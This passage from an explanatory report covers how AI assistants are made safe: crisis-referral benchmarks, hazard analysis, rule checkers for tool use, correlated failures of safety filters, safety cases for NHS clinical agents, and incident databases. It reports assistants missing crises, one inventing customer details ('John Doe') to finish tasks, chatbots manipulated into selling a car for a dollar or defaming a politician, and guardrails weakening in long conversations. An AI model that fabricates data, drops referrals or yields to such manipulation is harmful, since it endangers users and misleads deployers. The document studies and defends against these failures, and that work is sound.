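Every model had received all five signs in both versions before the scored reply, so missing feedback cannot explain the gap. Grok 4.3 did not acknowledge any distress in 57 per cent of the spread-out conversations, which suggests it had a wrong picture of the user. GPT-5.5 suggested support, at least gently, in 71 per cent of them, so it seems usually to have detected that something was wrong but misjudged how firmly to respond.

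Peart and colleagues suggest that developers' guidelines may partly explain the results. Anthropic asks Claude to protect the user's interests even beyond the request, while OpenAI tells its assistant never to override what the user or developer has asked for. Their experiment could not test this explanation. They also ran the models without system instructions and with reasoning switched off, so finished products may behave differently. A Claude model scored the replies and might have favoured other Claude models, although a researcher who rescored 80 replies blind agreed closely with its scores.

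An assistant can recognise that a user is in crisis and still not refer them to help. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout et al., 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, with the user's side written by clinicians. In 35.3 per cent of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it left out at least one step towards help that the clinicians had specified. Most of these conversations still offered some route to a person, but in 18 per cent of them the final reply offered none. If a developer assumed that the models had missed the distress and trained them to detect it better, this fault would remain.

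In at least one comparison, a newer model detected a crisis earlier than an older one. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) found that, in a simulated conversation about suicidal thoughts, GPT-5-mini scored 8.6 out of 10 for detecting the crisis in its first reply. The older GPT-4o reached a similar score only around the ninth or tenth turn, after the simulated user had made the crisis explicit.

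There is much less evidence on unneeded and abandoned referrals. Every conversation in *DistressBench* involves someone in distress, so it cannot show how often models refer people who are fine. *DistressBench* and Peart and colleagues' test both score only one reply per conversation, so neither would reveal an assistant that drops the subject in later replies. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer.

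### What the deployer and developer cannot see

The university and the developer are above the assistant in the control diagram. The university sets the assistant's instructions, and the developer trains the model and decides when to replace it.

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback it probably has | Feedback it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Replies and referrals | The student's next message | Whether the student contacted anyone |
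| University (deployer) | System instructions, list of services, choice of product | Number of users, ratings, complaints | Which conversations needed a referral and did not get one |
| Developer | Training, usage rules, new versions | Test scores, reports from deployers | How the model behaves under this university's instructions, and what happened to the students |

This diagram shows the student as the controlled process, which fits only part of the conversation. Rismani and colleagues note that an AI assistant can be a controlled process in one context and a controller in another. The student controls the assistant when the student asks it for a shorter introduction, and the roles reverse when the assistant tries to persuade the student to ring a counsellor.

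After a referral, the student may stop replying. The assistant then receives the same feedback whether the student rang the counsellor, went to sleep or came to harm. The university may see only a high rating for help with the essay.

Accurate feedback can also mislead. Leveson and Thomas mention sensors that correctly report zero wheel speed when an aircraft's wheels have locked but it is still moving. A developer's test scores can mislead in the same way. OpenAI reported that GPT-5's compliance with its rules for responding to delusion, psychosis and mania had risen from 27 to 93 per cent. Peart and colleagues point out that those results come from conversations in which the user states the distress clearly. They find the same gap in the laws of California and New York, which require developers of companion chatbots to refer users for help if they express suicidal thoughts or self-harm,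 but do not cover distress that emerges indirectly.

The university could easily get one piece of the missing feedback by having its counselling service ask new arrivals whether the assistant had sent them, and report only a weekly total. Nobody would have to read students' conversations. If the assistant made forty referrals and only one student arrived, that would suggest the referrals weren't working.

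### Trials of STPA on AI systems

Rismani and colleagues tried STPA on three AI systems, none of them a conversational assistant, and used what they learned to write a guideline called Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE). One system, under development in the Netherlands, warns doctors that a premature baby may have sepsis. Another, under development in Canada, adjusts insulin doses for people with diabetes without waiting for a human decision. The third case covered text-to-image platforms that artists use for storyboards.

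PHASE keeps STPA's four steps, with some changes. It counts the loss of creativity and diversity alongside injury and death. It also adds a type of cause that STPA did not usually consider, in which a model changes through retraining or wider use and the safeguards around it are not updated to match. An assistant's deployer would need to check for this cause every time the developer released a new version.

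The guideline's four claimed benefits are as follows:

- Analysts can find hazards that arise between parts, such as a sepsis alert that passes its accuracy tests but reaches a doctor who trusts it too much.
- They can include social harms and social causes, such as a reviewer who has too little time to check a dataset before launch.
- They can trace a harm back to the people who were in a position to prevent it.
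- They can update the analysis as the model, its users or the organisation changes.

The evidence for these benefits is mainly the lead author's reflection on the three analyses. The study did not apply an older method to the same systems, so it cannot show what STPA found that failure mode and effects analysis would have missed. Leveson and Thomas report many such comparisons in other industries. They say STPA found everything the older methods found and more, at much lower cost, but they also developed STPA.

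Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, call STPA labour-intensive and dependent on experts, and they used GPT-4o to speed it up. Their example, a tool within ChatGPT that recommends walking trails, is closer to an assistant than any of the PHASE cases. They listed 20 stakeholder groups, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. The language model could work through all the losses in a few minutes for less than two dollars.

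One of the 50 hazards was that the system recommends trails in dangerous conditions. To illustrate the later steps, Hong and colleagues instead chose poor personalisation, the lack of a monitoring dashboard and the lack of a way to withdraw consent. By Leveson and Thomas's rules, a missing dashboard is a possible cause of a hazard and should not be on the list. Easily generated suggestions give the analyst more entries to judge, and judging them takes expertise that was already scarce.

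### Access, disagreement and missing probabilities

An outsider can rarely draw the whole control diagram. Rismani and colleagues chose their cases partly because they could work closely with the people building the systems. For the insulin case, the lead author met two researchers every month for eight months. The university in the example has no such access, so it does not know how the developer trains the model and may not know when the software drops old messages. It can still write the requirements in the table, test the product against them, and turn the gaps in its diagram into questions to ask before signing the contract.

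People may also disagree about which hazards matter and what a safe response is. The support workers in Peart and colleagues' study, who work in the same service, agreed on the right strength of reply in 15 of 18 cases. The clinicians who checked scores for *DistressBench* agreed least, at 75.1 per cent, about whether a reply had recognised the crisis. They differed over whether the reply must name the distress or could show recognition in other ways. STPA cannot settle such questions, but Rismani and colleagues claim that writing down the losses first lets people challenge omissions. For example, a student representative could ask why privacy is not on the university's list.

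Leveson and Thomas leave out probabilities deliberately. They argue that software and people do not fail at random as worn parts do, so a calculated failure rate would mean little. Their handbook ranks results by the losses they lead to. That does not help the university choose between missing, late and abandoned referrals, since all three can end in a death. Tests like Peart and colleagues' can supply a rate for each, but each rate applies only to the model, script and instructions tested. When the signs came gradually, the share of replies that did not suggest any support ranged from 1 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 69 per cent for Grok 4.3, so the choice of model could matter a great deal.

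### From requirements to rules for tools

A requirement such as "return to the subject" still depends on the model to carry it out. When an assistant operates other software, a separate program can check each action before it runs. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses STPA to work out what such a program should enforce.

Doshi and colleagues use the example of an assistant that can list calendar events, change them and send emails. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a meeting with a colleague. The assistant moves the meeting and reveals the reason in an email to colleagues. Other hazards include moving a high-priority meeting and deleting a critical event. The researchers derive two requirements from the losses at stake and make each precise enough for a program to check.

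| Requirement | Specification |
|---|---|
| Notification emails leave out private information unless the user authorises it | Event details are private to people who are not attending, and no email may contain data that is private from its recipient |
| The assistant promptly tells the other attendees about any change | One email to every attendee directly follows each change to an event |

The checking program could block an action, require one, allow one without asking, or ask the user to confirm. To do so, it would need labels showing which data is private and which tools can send information outside. Doshi and colleagues propose adding these labels to the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools.

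So far they have tested the idea only as a formal model in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. Alloy's analyser examines every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. Without the rules, it quickly found a sequence that leaked private data into an email. With the rules, it found none, and the assistant could still reschedule an event and notify the participants. They have yet to build the planned program that would enforce the rules on a working assistant.

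The guarantee also depends on correct labels. If the clinic appointment is labelled "public", the email passes every check. Doshi and colleagues confine their proposal to assistants with a narrow task, because precise requirements are hard to state for a general assistant. Assigning the label "student at risk" would require the same judgement that most models got wrong in Peart and colleagues' test.

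### Blocking an action and finishing the task

When an action is blocked, the assistant still has the same task but one fewer way to do it. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) studied what happens next, using simulated airline and shop customers. The assistants ran on two small models that anyone can download. In some trials, the same model also checked each proposed action against the company's rules and could send it back up to three times.

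In the shop, checking intercepted 94 per cent of GPT-OSS-20B's rule-breaking actions. The table shows how many tasks the assistants completed, and how many of those they completed without breaking a rule.

| Model and setting | Completed, no checker | Completed safely, no checker | Completed, with checker | Completed safely, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
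| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

These results are weak evidence that blocking leaves tasks undone. The assistants completed almost nothing safely without a checker, and adding one barely changed the total they completed. They most often broke the rules by inventing customers' details. When one customer hesitated to share personal information, the assistant looked up "John Doe" at postcode 12345, and the simulated shop accepted those details. Sah and colleagues found that a checker which only reads text struggles to tell whether such details came from the customer. The clearest drawback was the extra computing, since the versions with a checker processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text.

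*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of rules for agents and gave this trade-off its lowest certainty rating because the evidence comes from one study that has not been repeated. It also found that the guarantees of run-time checks cover single steps or short sequences, never a whole task. Writing the rules is also difficult. On one benchmark, only 25 to 34 per cent of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language kept the meaning.

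Sometimes the trade-off is clear without an experiment. Suppose the university's filter blocks any reply that discusses suicide. It may prevent a harmful answer, but a student who has just asked for help receives a refusal that doesn't say how to reach a counsellor. Rein and colleagues cite earlier research that found clinically inadequate refusals discourage people from seeking help. Doshi and colleagues' scheme allows rules that require an action as well as rules that forbid one, so a filter built on it could replace the blocked reply with one that names an available counsellor.

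## Layers of safeguards and the safety case

The university's filter will miss some harmful replies, so engineers would normally put other safeguards behind it, an approach called *defence in depth*. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) contrasts this with relying on one extremely dependable technique, and argues that no AI safety technique is dependable enough to use alone.

The British psychologist James Reason compared such defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a barrier, each hole is a weakness, and harm follows when the holes line up. Reason distinguished two kinds of hole, as *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* explains. *Latent failures* lie in management and design, such as the pharmacy chain's decision not to test questions about two drugs. *Active failures* are mistakes by front-line staff, such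 as a pharmacist who approves the sale without looking at the packets.

*The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes the holes in Reason's model as opening and closing at random, but many of the holes in an assistant's safeguards stay open. A tired pharmacist may miss one dangerous pair of drugs and catch the next, but a filter that misses a phrase today will probably miss it tomorrow, for every customer who uses the filter.

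### Multiplying the misses

Suppose three safeguards each miss 10 per cent of dangerous replies. Out of 10,000 such replies, the first misses 1,000. If the safeguards' misses are independent, the second misses 100 of those and the third misses 10 of the 100, so 0.1 per cent get through. But if all three miss the same 1,000 replies, the second and third add nothing, and 10 per cent get through.

A *common-cause failure* is one in which several safeguards fail together for the same reason. Even a small one can account for most of the replies that get through. Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 replies use wording that none of the three safeguards recognises, and that each safeguard independently misses another 800 of the remaining 9,800. About 205 replies then get through, roughly twenty times as many as if the safeguards failed fully independently. A fourth safeguard with the same blind spot would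 stop about five of them.

### Why an assistant's safeguards fail together

Many filters are themselves language models, trained on much the same text as the model they check. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far such models share their mistakes. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or left it open, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Each model was wrong on 28 to 36 per cent of the 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

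Kohli converted this into an equivalent number of independent votes, *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*), where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors (0 when the errors are unrelated, 1 when they are identical). Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with that correlation would never raise the total above 2.6. The items were not about safety, and a third came from the ones people disagreed on most, so some of the shared errors were matters of opinion.

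Buying filters from different companies may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, so better filters may be more likely to fail together. Mixing different kinds of check looks more promising. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found that language models checking the same actions often missed the same dangerous ones, while the errors of a fixed set of rules and one model were close to independent. The pharmacy could pair its model with a table of drug interactions, although that would not help if both relied on the database with the blank field.

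A long conversation can also weaken several safeguards at once. Suppose the user with type 1 diabetes had first asked about skipping breakfast, then about fasting for a day, then for three, and only then for ten. To a filter that reads one message at a time, the last request may look like a small change to a plan the assistant has already approved. The model's context includes its own earlier encouragement, and after a week of praise the user may be less likely to balk at ten days than at the start.

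In simulated mental-health conversations in *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026), models tended to refuse an extreme request made at the start but were more likely to lapse in the later turns of conversations that escalated slowly. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes a similar problem with privacy, in which an assistant refuses to disclose a protected fact about someone but reveals enough related details over many turns for the user to infer it.

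Showing the filter the whole conversation is the obvious remedy, but some filters perform poorly on long texts. *LongGuard* (2026) tested 15 filters and classed two as robust and two as collapsing completely. The other 11 failed in various ways, but less completely. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI announced updates meant to detect risk as it builds up over time.

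### Arguing that a system is safe enough

A deployer can use a *safety case* to judge whether several imperfect safeguards are good enough together. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe its three basic parts in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. A *claim* is a statement that is either true or false. *Evidence*, such as a test report, establishes facts. An *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim. A *defeater* is a reason to doubt any of these.

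Aftab's thesis gives the example of a prototype that calculates a daily insulin dose for women with diabetes in pregnancy. It multiplies the patient's weight in kilograms by 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the trimester. A woman who weighs 70 kilograms in the third trimester would get a dose of 63 units. If she enters her weight in pounds, 154, and the software treats it as kilograms, the dose is 139 units.

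| Part of the safety case | In the insulin prototype |
|---|---|
| Claim | The prototype is acceptably safe for calculating a patient's total daily dose |
| Argument | The system is safe if it controls every hazard in the log; for a wrong dose, it asks for kilograms, rejects implausible values and asks the patient to confirm |
| Evidence | Test reports on the calculation and on how accurately the software extracts weights and trimesters |
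| Defeater | 154 is a plausible weight in kilograms, and the patient may confirm it because it is the number she typed |

Aftab acknowledged that one part of the argument was unfinished, the claim that the software can recognise its own uncertainty. In a separate experiment, a model trained to estimate its uncertainty gave an average score of 0.10 to familiar descriptions of symptoms and 2.03 to unfamiliar requests. A monitor could use such a score to pass unfamiliar requests to a clinician. The score would probably help less with "154", which looks like any other weight.

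### An agent used in NHS hospitals

The thesis then analyses a working system under the pseudonym Hinata. Hinata telephones patients after cataract surgery, asks about five symptoms and decides whether they need to return to hospital. Its language-understanding component assigns each reply to one of a fixed set of meanings. Scripted rules and a small trained model then choose the next step, and templates supply the words. Aftab leaves assistants built on large language models to future work.

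Aftab first classified failures by whether they arose in the software, the hardware, the user or the surroundings. The taxonomy separates *misunderstanding*, in which the software assigns the wrong meaning, from *non-understanding*, in which it finds no meaning. Non-understanding is safer because the software can ask again. Aftab then used SHARD's guide words to trace failures at each step to four hazards, which the development team and clinicians rated in workshops.

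| Hazard | Likelihood | Severity | Failures that could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient who needs referral is not referred | Low | Major | Misunderstood or missing answer; wrong entry by a supervisor |
| Patient is referred unnecessarily | Low | Minor | Misunderstood or missing answer; wrong entry by a supervisor |
| Referral comes too late | Low | Major | Delay by a supervisor |
| Agent misidentifies the patient | Low | Major | Wrong or missing detail |

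A missed referral could cause a patient to lose much of their sight, for example if a detached retina goes untreated. The group rated its likelihood as low because Hinata has "multiple, independent safety barriers", including confirmation by the patient and review by staff. These barriers seem less independent than that description suggests. Staff review calls where the software has low confidence, plus a routine sample, so they may never see a call that it misinterpreted with high confidence. They also work mainly from a transcript, which may contain the same speech-recognition error that caused the agent's mistake, although they can listen to the recording if the patient has consented. Reading the summary back to the patient is a better check on such errors, since the patient knows what they said.

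The safety case breaks the claim about missed referrals into smaller claims about each stage of the conversation. For the understanding stage, it requires the software to recognise at least 90 per cent of mentions of critical symptoms. Software that just met this target would miss one mention in ten, and the later safeguards would have to catch nearly all of those. The workshops produced a judgement of how well the safeguards would do this, but no measured rate for all of them together.

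Aftab showed the results to one technical and two clinical stakeholders, in interviews of about 40 and 30 minutes. They found the hazards realistic and saw human review as an essential fallback. The medical director valued the safety case as a "governance wrapper" that could reassure a hospital's board, and the chief technology officer said it forced people to think in a structured way. No patients took part. These three favourable opinions suggest that practitioners can use the method, but they do not show whether it prevents harm.

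### Clinical safety standards and templates for AI

England already has standards that call for this kind of work, DCB0129 for manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. The manufacturer keeps a hazard log and writes a clinical safety case report that can serve every customer. Each hospital must then assess the product in its own setting.

Practice falls well short of this. For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025. Among the deployments for which they obtained assurance data, 17.3 per cent had both safety cases and 70.1 per cent had neither. A product with missing paperwork is not necessarily dangerous, and a widely used product could be counted many times. But BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture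 to support envisaged digital transformation* reports that nobody routinely monitors or enforces compliance.

Oskrochi and colleagues call the standards a legal requirement. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* describes a weaker duty for health bodies to "have regard to" the current versions, though they may have to comply with future ones. The current versions date from 2018, and NHS England acknowledges that they do not adequately address AI. A consultation on revising them closed in September 2026.

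Lee and colleagues offer safety case templates for AI systems, which lack the precise specification and fixed design that traditional safety cases assume. The templates cover four recurring difficulties: developers discover what a model can do only after training it, there may be no agreed right answer to test against, the system keeps changing (sometimes because another company updates the model), and somebody has to set a threshold for acceptable risk. Where there is no agreed right answer, a deployer can argue that its assistant is no worse than the service it replaces. That argument supports the assistant's safety only if the old service was safe, which nobody may have formally assessed.

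A deployer also needs evidence about the model itself. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) say in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that customers would benefit from a safety case for the general-purpose model that they could build into their own safety cases, but that frontier developers do not currently provide one.

### How many trials are enough

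If an assistant fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This equals 0.05 when *n* ≈ 3/*p*. After that many trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, because a system with a rate of *p* or worse would pass at most one time in twenty. The last column of the table assumes the pharmacy's 200,000 questions a year.

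| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time for the pharmacy to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | Half a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 5 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 8 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | 15 years |

A single failure raises the last requirement to about 4.7 million trials. If the judge records no failures but detects only 90 per cent of those that occur, the requirement is 3.3 million.

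Showing that one safeguard misses fewer than 10 per cent of dangerous replies takes 29 trials without a miss, so testing three safeguards separately takes 87. Multiplying the three rates gives a combined miss rate of 0.1 per cent, which would take 2,995 trials to establish directly. But the multiplication assumes that the safeguards fail independently, and testing them separately provides no evidence of that.

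The trials must also reflect the questions, users and conversation lengths the assistant will encounter. Asking the same 100 questions 30,000 times each would not achieve this. OpenAI reported that, during limited internal use, a model built to work on its own for long periods showed unwanted behavior that earlier tests had not captured. The company paused access, wrote new tests and strengthened the safeguards before restoring access. Limited release can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but it exposes some users to them.

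Failure-free trials of one version are only indirect evidence about the next. Hinata's requirements include retraining at least every three months, so a team that restarted its count after each retraining would need a million calls a month to rule out a failure rate of one in a million.

A change in users can have a similar effect even if the software stays the same. Suppose an assistant fails one in 1,000 users who write in a second language and one in a million other users. If second-language users make up 1 per cent of the total, the overall failure rate is about 11 in a million. If their share grows to 10 per cent, the rate rises to about 101 in a million.

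### Deciding what risk to accept

No finite number of trials without a failure can show that the risk is zero, so somebody has to decide when a system is safe enough. British safety practice uses the phrase *as low as reasonably practicable*, which means that an organisation must keep reducing a risk until further reduction would be impractical or would cost far too much for the safety gained.

The NHS risk matrix that Aftab uses has five grades based on a similar idea. Grade 5 is unacceptable, and grade 4 requires action. Grade 3 is acceptable only when further reduction is impractical. Grade 2 is acceptable when further reduction is impractical or its cost would outweigh the benefit, and grade 1 needs no action. A missed referral by Hinata has low likelihood and major severity, which makes it grade 3. Hinata's operators therefore cannot rely on the low likelihood alone and must also look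 for practical improvements, such as reviewing more of the calls in which the software was confident.

Checking the pharmacy's database for blank fields takes little effort and is clearly practicable. If a pharmacist spent five minutes reviewing each of 200,000 answers, the work would take nearly 17,000 hours a year, which the chain might reasonably call impractical. It would still have to consider less demanding options, such as reviewing only answers about medicines known to cause serious bleeding. The judgement also depends on who makes it, because the chain pays for the review while its customers bear the risk.

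### Do safety cases improve decisions?

Supporters argue that a safety case exposes weak reasoning before anyone relies on it. The insulin prototype's safety case is a good example because it documented a missing safeguard instead of presenting the existing ones as sufficient. NHS England's focus groups also wanted to keep mandatory standards, although they included clinical safety officers, whose profession exists because of those standards.

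The opposite worry is that people decide to release a product and then write a document to justify it. The Hinata case cannot settle this, because Aftab wrote it for a system that hospitals were already using. Parts of it read like justification after the fact. Its argument for trusting the division into components, for example, is that the components make up the system and that mitigation at each level gives assurance, which largely restates the claim.

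Barrett and colleagues think the danger is growing. They argue that a good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system, but time pressure reduces scrutiny and AI can now produce documents that appear coherent without anyone understanding them. They propose that the person approving a release should have to explain the safety argument, predict how the system would behave, challenge the reasoning and say what they do not understand. When they tried the method on two scenarios, they found that it led them to change the design as well as the document. They also devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding, but nobody has taken them yet.

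## Collections of reported incidents

Tests before release show how an assistant behaves in situations that testers thought to try. To find out what has gone wrong in actual use, researchers often use public incident databases, which editors or software compile from news reports, court filings and company statements.

### What counts as an incident

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. They do not judge whether each allegation is true, so many incident titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly".

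A near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the damage. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant approves taking naproxen with ibuprofen, and the customer's sister, a nurse, takes one packet away. Editors could record that if somebody documented it. They usually would not record an answer blocked by the assistant's own filter, because the safeguard worked as designed. They also would not normally record a wrong answer that nobody relied on. A safety engineer would want to know about both, since the filter may miss the next dangerous answer and the next customer may believe a wrong one.

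The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository also relies on people to review its entries. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) quotes its definition of an incident as a "sudden" event that becomes public and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to build its monitor from news articles. The monitor includes incidents that have led to harm and *hazards*, which are events that could plausibly do so. In mid-September 2026, it listed about 17,048 incidents and hazards. Two months later, the highest incident number in the AI Incident Database was 1828. That number is only a rough guide to the database's size because editors retire some numbers when they merge duplicates.

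The OECD's broader entry rules explain part of this difference. One OECD entry describes a company's study of AI agents that developed their own shorthand in a simulation. The AI Incident Database normally excludes problems that stay inside a test.

A single entry can cover harm to many people. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Wave of Psychosis and Mental Health Crises* (2025) covers at least 12 reported hospitalisations and one death. The AI Incident Database has one entry for a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people.

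A reliable total for chatbots is hard to extract. The OECD has a tag for them, and the AI Incident Database tags the products and types of system involved, but the database's editors do not have to add those tags to older records. Atherton (2026) gives a narrower count in *AI Incident Roundup*, which sorts the 148 records added between May and July 2026 by theme. Eleven were in a group about chatbots and self-harm, violence or other personal risks, although one of these, judging by its title, involved a video instead of a chatbot. At least eight of the eleven events happened in 2024 or 2025. Invented legal citations, which also come from assistants, were in another group.

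### Misuse and harm to bystanders

Li and colleagues combined the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC and kept the 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault. They left out the OECD's monitor because software curates it and it defines incidents more broadly. Two researchers coded the incidents, assigning each up to two harms and as many failure modes as applied, and discussed every disagreement.

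Failure modes related to use appeared 301 times, compared with 118 for development and evaluation, 112 for design and 9 for release. The table lists the most common individual failure modes, which can overlap.

| Failure mode | Stage | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use, such as fraud or fake pornography | Use | 198 |
| Problematic collection or use of data | Design | 86 |
| Undisclosed or unwelcome use, such as cheating in schoolwork | Use | 80 |
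| Hallucination | Development and evaluation | 56 |
| Failure to meet contextual norms, such as producing gibberish | Development and evaluation | 36 |
| Poor-quality training data | Design | 25 |
| Improper use, such as unchecked output in professional work | Use | 23 |

Most incidents harmed people who were not using the system, such as the subject of a fake pornographic image. Among incidents that harmed users or the company behind the system, hallucination was the most common failure mode.

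Only 219 of the 499 incidents involved systems that produced text. Another 93 involved images, 76 video, 49 audio and 62 more than one kind of output. Hallucination was prominent among the text systems, but malicious use was the most common failure mode in every other category. The total of 198 malicious uses is therefore a poor guide to what goes wrong with assistants.

The severity of some cases is also uncertain, because Li and colleagues coded the worst plausible outcome when a report did not establish whether harm had occurred. In one incident, a chatbot convinced a user to have their dog put down. The researchers did not know whether this was the wrong decision, but they treated it as wrong.

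Li and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier analysis of 639 AI incidents of all kinds, which found that the person using the system suffered most of the harm and that most of it was not malicious. They attribute the difference to generative AI. The methods may also have contributed, because the earlier researchers used language models to classify the incidents.

### Conversations that hurt the deployer

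In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied harm from the deployer's point of view. They reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database, social media and news sites, and kept 68 harmful conversations. Each conversation had to involve a text assistant, have credible evidence such as screenshots, and be capable of harming the organisation that offered the assistant. All or much of its exact wording also had to be public.

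In one RealHarm case, a user manipulated a car dealer's chatbot into agreeing to sell a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar, according to the AI Incident Database's *ChatGPT* page. In another, Meta's BlenderBot falsely called a Dutch politician a terrorist.

Reputational damage was the main harm to deployers in 87 per cent of cases, legal liability in just over 10 per cent, and financial loss in two cases. Le Jeune and colleagues attributed 76 per cent of incidents to flaws in the model, 15 per cent to intentional abuse and 9 per cent to technical faults. More than a third of incidents involved misinformation or fabrication, the most common of their ten hazard categories. The deployer made no changes after 69 per cent of incidents, patched the system after 19 per cent and shut it down after 12 per cent.

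All four authors work for Giskard, which tests AI systems, so they have a commercial interest in showing that models have flaws that standard protections miss. They have published the conversations and their code, so other researchers can check their judgements.

### Why the two studies disagree

Li and colleagues found misuse to be the most common problem, while Le Jeune and colleagues found model flaws. Their results differ mainly because they selected different events. A criminal who clones an executive's voice to steal money produces no conversation between a user and a text assistant, so the case can enter Li and colleagues' data but not Le Jeune and colleagues' dataset, RealHarm. MIT researchers, who use a language model to classify the whole AI Incident Database, also found that people had caused about half of the incidents intentionally, and that the most common purpose of the systems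 involved was to generate deepfake video.

The studies also assign causes differently. When a lawyer files citations that an assistant invented, Li and colleagues record both hallucination and improper use, because the lawyer should have checked them. RealHarm's percentages for its three causes add up to 100, which suggests that each conversation was assigned only one. The studies can also differ on who was harmed. In the BlenderBot case, RealHarm counts the damage to Meta, while Li and colleagues' method would count the politician as a person harmed by a system she was not using.

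The results are closer when only text incidents are compared. Hallucination appears in 56 of Li and colleagues' incidents, or 11 per cent. If all 56 came from text systems, it would appear in about 26 per cent of the text incidents, compared with more than a third for misinformation and fabrication in RealHarm. RealHarm is the closer match for the pharmacy, while Li and colleagues' study would be more useful to a government worried about fraud and fake pornography.

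### Replaying the conversations through filters

Le Jeune and colleagues tested whether moderation systems would have caught these incidents. They ran ten such systems on the 68 harmful conversations and on 68 safe versions in which they had rewritten the assistant's replies. They also asked three general-purpose language models to act as moderators.

| System | Harmful conversations caught, out of 68 | Safe conversations flagged, out of 68 |
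|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| LangChain Eval | 47 | 8 |
| Lakera | 38 | 33 |
| Granite Guardian | 34 | 17 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 29 | 12 |
| Mistral Moderation | 29 | 19 |
| ShieldGemma | 24 | 12 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 |
| Perspective | 7 | 0 |
| *General models:* GPT-4o | 61 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51 | 2 |

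LLM Guard caught more of the harmful conversations than any of the other nine moderation systems, but it also flagged more than half of the safe ones. OpenAI's and Perspective's filters raised no false alarms but missed nearly all of the harmful conversations. A general filter can't recognise many of the failures, because it has no source of facts for checking claims and no information about the limits of an assistant's authority, such as that a car dealer's assistant isn't authorised to give cars away.

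The general models had some advantages. Their instructions listed the ten hazard categories, which Le Jeune and colleagues had derived from these same incidents. GPT-4o had also written the first drafts of the safe replies. International news had covered several of the conversations, so the models' training data may have included accounts of them.

Some of the false-alarm figures are probably too low. For filters that could not read a whole conversation, an alarm on either side's messages counted as catching a harmful conversation, but only an alarm on the assistant's messages counted as a false alarm in the safe versions. A filter that flagged abusive messages from customers could therefore get credit for catching harmful conversations without being penalized for flagging safe ones.

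The choice of conversations biases the test against the filters. Incidents become public only when the deployer's safeguards, if it has any, fail to stop them, so the test leaves out dangerous replies that a filter had already blocked. It shows that many known failures could get past the filters of early 2025, but it can't show what share of all harmful replies those filters would stop.

### What the counts leave out

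The AI Incident Database added 108 records in the three months to January 2026 and 148 in the three months to July, according to Atherton. This 37 per cent increase could reflect more harm, more use of AI, more press coverage or more work by editors. If people had twice as many conversations with assistants in the later period, the risk per conversation might have fallen. The OECD reports that incidents have declined as a share of AI news, but that share would also fall if journalists wrote more about other AI topics, such as companies' share prices.

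Editors' interests can strongly affect which incidents a collection includes. At least 15 of the 148 records from May to July concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton noticed reports of manipulated media around an election there and then searched local coverage for earlier cases. The search preserved incidents that the international press had largely ignored, but the number of records is weak evidence of how Kosovo compares with other countries.

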